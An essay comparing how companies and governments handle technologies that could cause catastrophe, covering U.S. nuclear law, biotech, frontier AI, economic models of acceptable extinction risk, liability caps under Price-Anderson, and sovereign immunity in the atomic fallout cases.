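# Private and State Control of Technologies That Could Cause Catastrophe: How the Incentives Differ

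## Who has held catastrophic technologies, and what control means

A few technologies can do more harm than their owners could ever repair. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, engineered pathogens are another, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have decided whether to build, test, sell or use some of these technologies, and companies have made those decisions for others.

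Governments built the atomic bomb, whereas companies build the most capable AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, lists 95 notable AI models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. The report lists the remaining two under "other" and has no category for governments.

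In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". He was gentler about the heads of the companies. As Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell believes that each of them would like to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would take the lead and investors would oust them.

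Russell claims that private firms are gambling with everyone's lives and that governments ought to stop them. Someone could accept both claims and still doubt that a government would gamble less if it held the technology itself.

### Four things that "control" can mean

People who argue over whether companies or governments should control AI often mean different things by "control". It can mean owning a technology, which is having legal title to the plant, material or software, or it can mean running it from day to day. It can also mean deciding whether to release or use the technology. For catastrophic technologies this is usually the most important power, although an accident can happen without anyone deciding anything. Finally, an outside body may have the power to overrule whoever decides, for example by withdrawing a licence or seizing the material.

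The *holder* of a dangerous technology is the firm or state that in practice decides whether to build, release or use it. The holder need not own the technology or have its own employees operate it. American nuclear law shows how far deciding, owning and operating can be separated.

### The atomic monopoly and its loosening

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nearly all U.S. nuclear technology under state control. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and made it the exclusive owner of all plants for producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission also took ownership of the material itself and compensated existing owners. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for making the material or for using it in weapons.

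The rules for bombs were even stricter. Private persons could not make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorization. The Commission itself needed the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year, to produce bombs, and the President decided whether it would hand weapons over to the armed forces.

Congress was willing to share only the power to operate facilities. The Commission could hire contractors to produce fissionable material in its plants if they reported on their work, accepted frequent inspections and followed its safety rules. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first bombs, under a contract of this general kind. A facility that the state owns and a private firm or university runs is a *contractor-operated laboratory*. Even at the height of the state monopoly, then, contractors' staff did some of the work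 and might handle plutonium every day, but they had no say over what became of it.

Other governments also kept nuclear weapons under state control, and no company has acquired any. Britain passed its own atomic energy act in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, one of which, South Africa, dismantled them.

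To allow nuclear electricity generation, the U.S. Congress loosened state control in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies own and run reactors under licences lasting up to forty years. The United States still owned the fuel, but licensees had to protect the government against claims for any damage the fuel caused. Congress reduced this exposure three years later by capping liability. If Congress declared a war or a national emergency, the Atomic Energy Commission could suspend licences, enter a plant to take back the fuel, or order the plant to run, but it would owe compensation for damage.

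Whether such a reactor was in private hands depends on whether that means ownership or final authority. The utility owned the building, employed the operators and decided when to generate power. But someone else owned the fuel, and the utility operated under a licence that the state had written and could revoke.

Private firms gained the right to own nuclear plants in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964, but the government kept the power to overrule them, and private nuclear weapons remained banned. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) announced that companies could own the fuel for the first time and said the government would keep the control over it that it needed. Under the U.S. Code's *Production facilities* section, the government is still the exclusive owner of plants that make bomb-grade quantities of nuclear material, apart from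 a short list of exceptions that includes licensed plants.

### Biology and AI

Biology never had a comparable monopoly, though states did run the large weapons programmes. The United States had one from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Soviet Union continued a much larger one after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, partly through an organization that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. No outside body could overrule it, because the Convention has no global agency responsible for inspection and enforcement (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

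Universities and companies developed the underlying techniques. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might spread and cause cancer, and they called for a pause on certain experiments. According to Vermeer, academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Today private firms synthesize DNA from sequences that customers send them. In 2009 several of the larger firms formed a consortium to screen orders and customers under rules they wrote themselves. Once a firm decides to ship an order, the customer decides what to do with the DNA.

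AI also reached companies without passing through a state monopoly, but it came from universities. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, and that by 2022 industry released all but three of the significant ones. Funding explains much of this shift. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. For 2023, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by firms and two built by governments.

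A *frontier AI company*, meaning a firm that develops the most capable general models, therefore starts with three of the four powers. It owns the model, runs it (often on rented computers) and decides whether to release it. In 2026, governments and AI companies openly disagreed about how far a government may overrule that decision.

Law only partly determines who has control, because some technologies are easier to take back than others. The 1954 Act could provide for the recapture of nuclear fuel because fuel sits in a known building. An AI model, by contrast, is a file, and Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer has put it online for anyone to download, very little can prevent its spread and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. After that, neither the developer nor anyone else controls the model.

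One precedent is encryption, which was the US government's domain alone before the 1970s. Vermeer describes how officials then tried for two decades to hold back strong encryption through export restrictions. Determined users got it anyway, and American software firms probably lost sales to foreign rivals. The comparison with AI is imperfect because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a state can count and withhold. Withholding chips gives governments some control over who builds the next model, but does little about a model already in circulation.

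### External cost and existential catastrophe

Whoever decides to take a risk seldom bears all of the harm if it goes wrong. The part that falls on other people is called the *external cost*. When a factory poisons a river, the owner may lose the factory, and the towns downstream lose their water. The prospect of losing the factory gives the owner a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one unless something makes the owner take the towns' loss into account as well.

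Almost all the harm from these technologies would fall on people other than those who control them. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. By the same arithmetic, a holder that adds 0.1% to the probability imposes an expected loss of eight million lives. If the holder is a company with 10,000 employees, about ten of those lives belong to its own staff. A state has far more of its own people at stake, though most of humanity lives elsewhere.

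People still disagree sharply about how likely such an outcome is. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Gowers, a mathematician, had until recently worried more about climate change than about AI. But the comparison between companies and states does not depend on Hubinger's figure, since a probability a hundred times smaller still gives the eight million expected deaths.

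An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from other disasters in kind as well as size, because most of the ways societies restrain dangerous conduct work after the event. Victims sue, voters turn a government out, and investigators find the fault so that engineers can fix it. These responses also deter people beforehand, but only because people expect someone to be left to carry them out. After an extinction, nobody is left to sue, vote or learn. If people survive a permanent loss, such as under a tyranny no one can remove, they may have no courts or elections to turn to.

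The missing chance to learn may matter most, because nuclear governance was, according to Klyman and Piliero, a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Just Security, the founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, also negotiated while people still felt the effects of the two bombs, and AI has produced nothing so visceral.

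People sometimes restrict a dangerous technology before it causes harm. In the 1970s, biologists paused their research before anyone had fallen ill, and in 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to agree on the restrictions under which it could resume. Scientists later called for a similar pause on editing the DNA of human embryos in ways that would pass to descendants, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and, Vermeer writes, did not stop it. Foresight is less reliable than hindsight, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to use hindsight. The restraints that matter are therefore those that apply before the decision, such as a licence, an inspection or a second person's refusal to sign.

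### The question and the six incentives

The history above cannot show whether private holders face weaker restraints than states, because the kind of owner and the kind of technology have mostly gone together. States held weapons they had built to threaten people, while companies held products they had built to sell. If the bomb and the chatbot have different records, the reason may be their purpose rather than their owner. Cases where one technology has had both kinds of owner are more informative, and nuclear energy provides several. All of the evidence comes from harms that people survived, so applying it to an existential catastrophe requires further argument.

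Six incentives might make the two kinds of holder behave differently:

- how much of the loss the decision-maker bears;
- whether anyone can sue the holder;
- what the holder is trying to gain, whether profit, security or something else;
- whom it is racing against;
- how many people must agree before it can act;
- who outside can see what it is doing.

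## How much of the loss the decision-maker bears

Suppose a new technology would bring society a benefit worth B, but with probability p would also cause a disaster costing L. The expected loss is pL, so society should go ahead only if pL is less than B, that is, if p is less than B/L.

A holder makes the same calculation with its own gains and losses. If it captures a share b of the benefit and bears a share s of the loss, it goes ahead whenever p is below bB/(sL). This limit is b/s times society's limit, so when b exceeds s, the holder accepts risks that society should refuse. A holder that bears a tenth of the loss and captures a tenth of the benefit would choose exactly as society should, so bearing only a small part of the loss is not enough to make a holder reckless.

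A holder can also be too cautious. A firm whose cheap vaccine saves millions of lives keeps little of that benefit, so if one bad batch could bankrupt the firm, it may take fewer risks than society would like.

### A worked example

Take a technology that would bring benefits of $1 trillion but might cause a disaster costing $100 trillion. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Who decides | Gain | Share of the loss, in dollars | Highest probability accepted |
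|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% |
| A firm | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10% |
| A state | $500 billion | $25 trillion | 2% |
| A state that also puts $2 trillion on strategic advantage | $2.5 trillion | $25 trillion | 10% |

The firm keeps $100 billion as profit, and its customers enjoy most of the remaining benefit. It can lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, and this limit also weakens the threat of lawsuits. The firm therefore accepts up to a 10% chance of disaster, when society should accept only 1%. The state's citizens receive half the benefit and would suffer a quarter of the loss, so the state accepts up to 2%, which is still twice what society should accept.

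Strategic advantage means military or political leverage over rival states. If the state values this advantage at $2 trillion, it becomes as reckless as the firm. The $2 trillion does not count towards society's benefit, because rival states lose whatever leverage the state gains.

The state's share of the loss is open to dispute. A quarter is roughly the United States' share of world output, but the country has only about 4% of the world's people. If the loss consists of lives, the country bears $4 trillion of the $100 trillion and would accept a risk of 12.5% even with no strategic aims. In this example, a state is more careful than the firm only if it bears more than 5% of the loss.

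The size of the disaster also matters. A loss of $100 trillion is about one year of world output, which is far too low a figure for human extinction. If the loss were a hundred times larger, society's limit would fall to 0.01% and the state's to 0.02%, or to 0.1% with strategic advantage included. The firm would still accept a 10% risk, because it cannot lose more than everything it owns. By this calculation, the case for preferring a state grows with the size of the disaster, unless strategic advantage grows too. With weapons it often does, because a more destructive weapon is usually a more effective threat.

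Firms and states disagree only about risks that lie between their limits. Both would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and refuse a 50% chance. Some estimates for AI fall in the disputed range. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, the firm in the table would go ahead, but the state would refuse unless it had strategic aims.

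### Why a state might feel its citizens' losses

Ministers and generals make a state's decisions, and they bear part of the loss to its citizens only if something ties their own fortunes to everyone else's. The example so far has left this out by counting whatever citizens suffer as a loss to the state. The economist Mancur Olson described one way that rulers' fortunes can be tied to those of their citizens.

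*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to put down roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson's explanation is that a bandit who is passing through has no reason to leave anything behind, while one who settles down and takes a regular share of what people produce wants them to produce more. The settled bandit therefore protects them from other thieves and pays for public goods such as order. Olson called this stake in the whole society's output an *encompassing interest*.

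The strength of the incentive depends on the ruler's share of national income. An autocrat who collects a third of it in taxes gains a third of any increase and loses a third of any fall. If he must accept or reject a gamble with the national income, b and s are equal and he chooses as the country should. His incentive to take precautions is weaker, because he pays their full cost and receives only a third of the benefit. Olson calculates that he will stop spending on public goods once another dollar adds less than three dollars to national income, although the country would gain from anything above one dollar.

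The same arithmetic applies to spending on safety. The firm in the table bears 1% of the loss, so it stops spending once another dollar prevents less than $100 of expected damage, while the state bears 25% and keeps spending until another dollar prevents less than $4 of expected damage.

Under this theory, a democracy should do better than an autocracy. Voters in the majority control taxation, as the autocrat does, but they also earn wages and profits, so they lose more when the economy shrinks. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it takes nothing from the minority and provides the ideal level of public goods.

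A ruler's encompassing interest leaves out foreigners and most future generations, because they pay the ruler no taxes and cast no votes. In an extinction, these two groups would suffer nearly all of the loss, so s could be small even for a perfectly representative government.

It also weakens when a leader expects to leave office soon. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a short reign does best to seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield during that reign. A leader with four years left has similarly little selfish reason to worry about a disaster twenty years away. This problem applies to elected leaders too, who often leave office sooner than dictators do.

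Rulers who answer to no electorate have a further reason to gamble because they can spend the country's wealth on their own ambitions, which cost much more than palaces. According to Olson, most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains, and satisfying the Soviet Union's dictators took a large part of the country's output. These goals made up the strategic advantage in the example, where they were enough to cancel the effect of the state's larger share of the loss.

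The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that secure rulers behave as Olson's theory predicts. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that the theory treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is serious because both men held power for decades and had about as large a stake in their countries as a ruler can have, yet they pursued policies that starved millions of the people whose work supported their regimes.

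### "They would die too"

Extinction would kill shareholders and ministers along with everyone else. This may seem to give both firms and states the strongest possible reason to be careful, and to make the limit on a firm's losses irrelevant.

Decision-makers who could die in a catastrophe have a real reason to avoid causing one. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Jones calculates that, at this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than US annual output per head. Few people would take that risk for an ordinary year's salary.

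But this restraint is small compared with the total loss. If the firm in the example has 10,000 employees, their lives are worth $100 billion at the official rate. Adding this to the $1 trillion that the firm can lose lowers the risk it accepts from 10% to about 9%. If the employees valued their lives ten times as highly, the firm would still accept a 5% risk.

A person's fear of death also does not grow with the number of other people at risk. Mountaineers accept a real chance of dying to reach a summit, and that is largely their own business. A founder who would accept a 2% chance of dying for wealth and a place in history has made the same kind of choice. But if the founder's project endangers everyone, eight billion people face that 2% chance without having chosen it, and most of them will get neither the wealth nor the fame. In the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle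 Häggström, who is 58, complains as one of the people exposed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström lives to 65.

Wanting to survive can even lead a holder to take more risk with a technology, if the technology might remove other dangers it faces. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to switch on an AI that could protect humanity from every other threat but might itself destroy humanity. Waiting makes the AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other threats for longer. If the risk from the AI falls by 10% a year and the other threats carry a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, the best time to switch it on is when its risk has fallen to about 1%.

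A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Nuclear war could destroy the government without wiping out humanity, so the government faces more danger each year than humanity does. If it puts the danger it faces at 1% a year, it will switch the AI on while the risk from the AI is still about 9%. Binder concludes that a newly published safety technique that cut this risk from 20% to 5% could increase the danger to humanity, because a government that would have waited at 20% might now go ahead.

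### How much risk would be worth taking?

The worked example measured everything in dollars, but an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, and a successful gamble on AI might make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones takes this into account and asks what a planner who cares equally about everyone would do.

In the simpler version of the model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, people consume e^(gT) times as much as they do today, if they are still alive, and the probability that they are is e^(−δT). A person who consumes c has a yearly well-being of

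u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is above 1, well-being cannot exceed ū, however much a person consumes.

The planner should keep using the AI as long as δ × v(c) is no greater than g. Here v(c) is the value of an extra year of life, measured in years of consumption, and equals u(c) divided by c × u′(c). For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, and at some point more growth is no longer worth the danger.

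Jones tries a growth rate of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, and admits to having made up the risk. The planner should then stop when v reaches 10. With γ = 1 this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one in three chance of dying out. With γ = 2 it takes four and a half years, by which time people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should never start for either γ. Since v starts at 6, the expected loss from a year of AI would be 2% of 6, or 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gained from growth.

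The answer depends so heavily on γ because of the ceiling on well-being. If today's American consumption is set to 1 and γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Well-being is therefore 6 today and could never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, which isn't worth much risk to the well-being we already have.

In a second version, society faces the whole risk at the moment it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table lists the highest chance of extinction that the planner should accept in return for various benefits.

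| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once, and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For γ = 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, and even infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk. Extinction takes away years of life, so gaining years offsets that loss in kind, without running into the ceiling on well-being that limits the value of wealth. Someone who could live to 200 instead of 100 has reason to accept a risk of dying now that no amount of money would justify.

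Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI does not lengthen lives, because a very long future is at stake and AI adds little to it. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises, to above 90% in one of Jones's calculations, because every later generation would also live longer.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same trade-off in a wider set of scenarios, including ones in which AI takes control and humanity dies out only later. Their results agree with the cautious columns of the table. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if some danger remained. They could reverse this result only by assuming that well-being has no upper limit.

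People who disagree about γ or about medicine will disagree widely about these limits on what society should accept. The ratio b/s does not depend on the limits. A holder whose share of the gain is ten times its share of the loss will go ahead at ten times society's limit, whatever that limit is.

### Leaders and everyone else

Population size cancels out of Jones's equations because each person shares equally in the growth and the danger. A selfish individual with an average stake would therefore choose the same limit as a planner who cares about everyone alive. This is the best case for the "they would die too" argument, which would hold if the person in charge gained only what everyone else gained.

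People who launch a powerful AI usually expect to gain more than the average person. They may get disproportionate profits and glory, as Bostrom (2026) puts it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Even if their stake matched the average among people now alive, that would not protect people not yet born. Jones adds that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people feel the two should not count as equal.

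Judged by consumption alone, richer people should accept less extinction risk in return for economic growth. With γ = 2, Jones's formula values a year of life at 7c − 1 times a person's annual consumption, where c is that consumption as a multiple of the American average. In return for growth of 10% a year, the average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only 0.14%, and someone who consumes half as much should accept 4%. The founders of AI companies are far richer than any of these people, so if they accept a substantial risk, extra consumption is unlikely to be the reason. They may think the risk is small or that a rival would do worse, or they may want something that money cannot yet buy.

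Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as Russell does. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live for another 1,400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If it added only 20 years to their lives, that chance would have to be below 33%.

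Bostrom concludes that the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it, not that anyone should launch at a 97% risk. He reaches this conclusion by taking into account that waiting can make the AI safer, and that most people would refuse a coin toss between instant death and twice as many years of life. Tom Houlden had already added the option of pausing to Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma*, and the version he corrected in August 2025 also finds that a pause is sometimes best. Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, though they are most of what an extinction would destroy.

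Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch of AI because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, the highest acceptable risk under his formula would be 25% for someone with 60 years left and 67% for someone with ten. Half of the world's people are younger than about 30, whereas most presidents and chief executives are much older. A leader who sincerely weighs life against death may therefore accept risks that most people should refuse, and this applies to governments as much as to companies.

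The order in which benefits and dangers arrive could also matter. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI will speed up growth only slowly, because almost every task in a chain of production must be automated before the whole chain runs faster. Doing damage requires breaking only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. If Jones is right, a politician who approves a dangerous system may face the harm while still in office and leave the benefits to a successor, so a short term would be a reason for caution. Shareholders are better placed, because their shares rise as soon as investors expect the benefits, and they can sell before any danger appears.

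### What people would pay to be safer

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. It threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit the deaths.

In the main calculation, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even if people care only about their own lives, they should spend 15.8% of national output on safety every year. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, the figure rises to 29.5%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of them it was zero, because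 the risk was tiny or money could do little about it.

Selfish people would want this spending, but none of them would pay for it alone. As Olson argued about public goods, one person in a society of a million pays the whole cost of a contribution and receives about a millionth of the gain. The same holds for a firm. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. The same cut is worth $1.1 billion to the firm in the worked example, counting its own value and the lives of its staff.

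In lecture slides from February 2026, Jones writes that AI companies "do not internalize the risks to all of us". He suggests that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, and asks whether it should raise the money by taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI. The 2025 paper's findings point to a larger sum, at least 1% of output, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

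That shortfall counts against governments as well as companies. The American government can tax, and its own agencies use the $10 million figure that makes the spending worthwhile. At that figure, its citizens stand to lose about 3,000 times as much from an extinction as the firm in the worked example, yet the government has so far not spent anything close to what Jones recommends.

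## Lawsuits, liability caps and state immunity

A government that will not pay for safety itself can let the victims of an accident sue whoever caused it. A company or state that expects to pay for all the harm its technology causes has good reason to prevent that harm. But victims may not be fully compensated if the company responsible lacks the money or the state responsible does not allow itself to be sued.

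### Why lawsuits deter firms only up to a point

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes a firm's behaviour. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. Society wants the x that minimises

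x + p(x)·L,

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm with assets y can never pay more than y. If it must pay for every accident it causes and cares only about its average costs, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(L, y).

As long as the loss L is smaller than y, the firm and society want the same level of care. Once L exceeds y, a larger possible loss gives the firm no reason to take more care.

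Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million. If it spends $1 million on care, the chance of an accident is 1%, and each doubling of its spending halves that chance.

| Possible loss | Care society wants | Resulting chance of accident | Care the firm takes | Resulting chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $1 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% | $1 million | 1% |
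| $1 trillion | $100 million | 0.01% | $1 million | 1% |

The firm will also start projects that it shouldn't. In the middle row, it expects to pay $1 million for care and $1 million in damages, so it will build any plant that earns more than $2 million. But the plant would cost society $20 million even with ideal care.

The formula assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than proper care. Because proper care frees a firm from liability, Shavell finds that some firms will take it even though they could not pay for the whole loss. In the example, with $10 billion at stake, full care becomes a firm's cheapest choice once it has assets of only about $2.5 billion. But under negligence a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to avoid a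 dangerous business.

Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to insure themselves. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell shows that this can make firms less careful. If the insurer can observe how careful a firm is, it will charge careful firms less, and the firm will take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe this, a fully insured firm bears none of the losses and takes no care. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might then save money on staff training, which the insurer can't easily check. Without the policy, it would at least have had its own $200 million at risk.

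Another remedy is to admit only firms with a minimum amount of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) writes that requiring either minimum assets or liability insurance may keep out poorer firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

### The three layers of reactor insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory for nuclear power in the US and set a *liability cap*, a legal limit on what firms must pay after an accident. Private companies would not build reactors without the cap. Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently to 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme now works.

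Private insurers provide the first layer of cover, $500 million for each reactor site. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. At that price, leaving aside their other costs and income, insurers would lose money if such a site needed a full payout more often than about once every 450 years.

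If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the industry owes an equal share of the excess for each large reactor it runs, up to $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion. Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

Operators owe nothing above $16.3 billion, and Congress decides on any further compensation. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress has committed to "thoroughly review" such an accident and take the necessary action, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

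No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident in the United States would be about $48 billion.

Critics of the Act call this gap a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The gap is wider for small reactors. Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the industry's pool, and total liability stops at $560 million. The company NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which together would produce about half as much power as one large reactor. The plant's private insurance would cover at most $74 million, and the government would pay the rest up to the limit.

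The total of $16.3 billion also overstates an operator's liability for its own mistakes. After an accident at a large reactor, insurers would pay the first layer, and the operator responsible would then owe the same $166 million per reactor as every other operator. It would also lose its plant, but that would happen even without a lawsuit.

The shared pool does give operators a reason to watch one another, since each of them pays for a disaster at anyone's plant. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers act as private regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that sells the first layer of coverage, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and passes on their recommendations. The operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and undergo its inspections. When one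 utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

The evidence that liability produced this system is mixed. According to the NRC, the mutual insurer covers the cost of cleaning up the operators' own sites, so part of the pressure comes from losses they would bear even if they weren't liable to others. Trout also credits the industry's fear of losing public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation.

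Trout, however, has a good answer to the complaint that a liability cap invites carelessness. Bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose, so a law that sets the cap well above the firm's assets and requires the firm to insure up to the cap makes it pay for more of the risk than it otherwise would. By Shavell's reasoning, this helps only if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, as nuclear inspectors apparently can.

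Contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities are liable for up to $16.6 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the government can promise to pay all of it for them. The department can fine contractors for safety violations, although a non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee. Employees can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking the rules.

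### Suing the state

Under *sovereign immunity*, nobody can sue a state unless it consents. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence roughly as they would sue a private employer. The Act exempts any "discretionary function", a term it does not define. Courts have read this exemption broadly enough to cover most of what a government does with a dangerous technology.

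Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission set off more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, alleging that fallout had caused some 500 deaths and injuries. A federal trial judge heard 24 representative claims, rejected 14 and upheld nine. The judge reasoned that immunity covered the high-level decision to test bombs but not the staff's failure to monitor the fallout fully or warn people about it.

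The government appealed and won all nine cases in *Allen v. United States* (Logan 1987). By then the Supreme Court had ruled, in a dispute over aircraft inspections, that immunity depended on whether a decision left room for policy judgment, not on the official's rank. The Commission had written a safety plan for each test, and nobody could show that the staff had disobeyed one, so the victims' complaint was really about the plans. Judge Logan agreed that the government could probably have made better plans, but held that this was not enough, because the exception applies even when officials abuse their discretion. The officials had weighed public safety against national security, and Logan did not think courts should reopen that choice.

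Judge McKay agreed with the result but plainly disliked it. The trial judge had found that the Commission decided against testing milk for fear of alarming the public and never measured each resident's exposure. McKay wrote that "the king can do no wrong" still held in all but trivial matters, and that only Congress could change this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU Law's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

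The ruling gives agencies an incentive to write vague safety instructions. McKay pointed out that the government could have lost its immunity if staff had departed from the safety plan. Detailed instructions therefore give future victims more grounds to sue if staff don't follow them.

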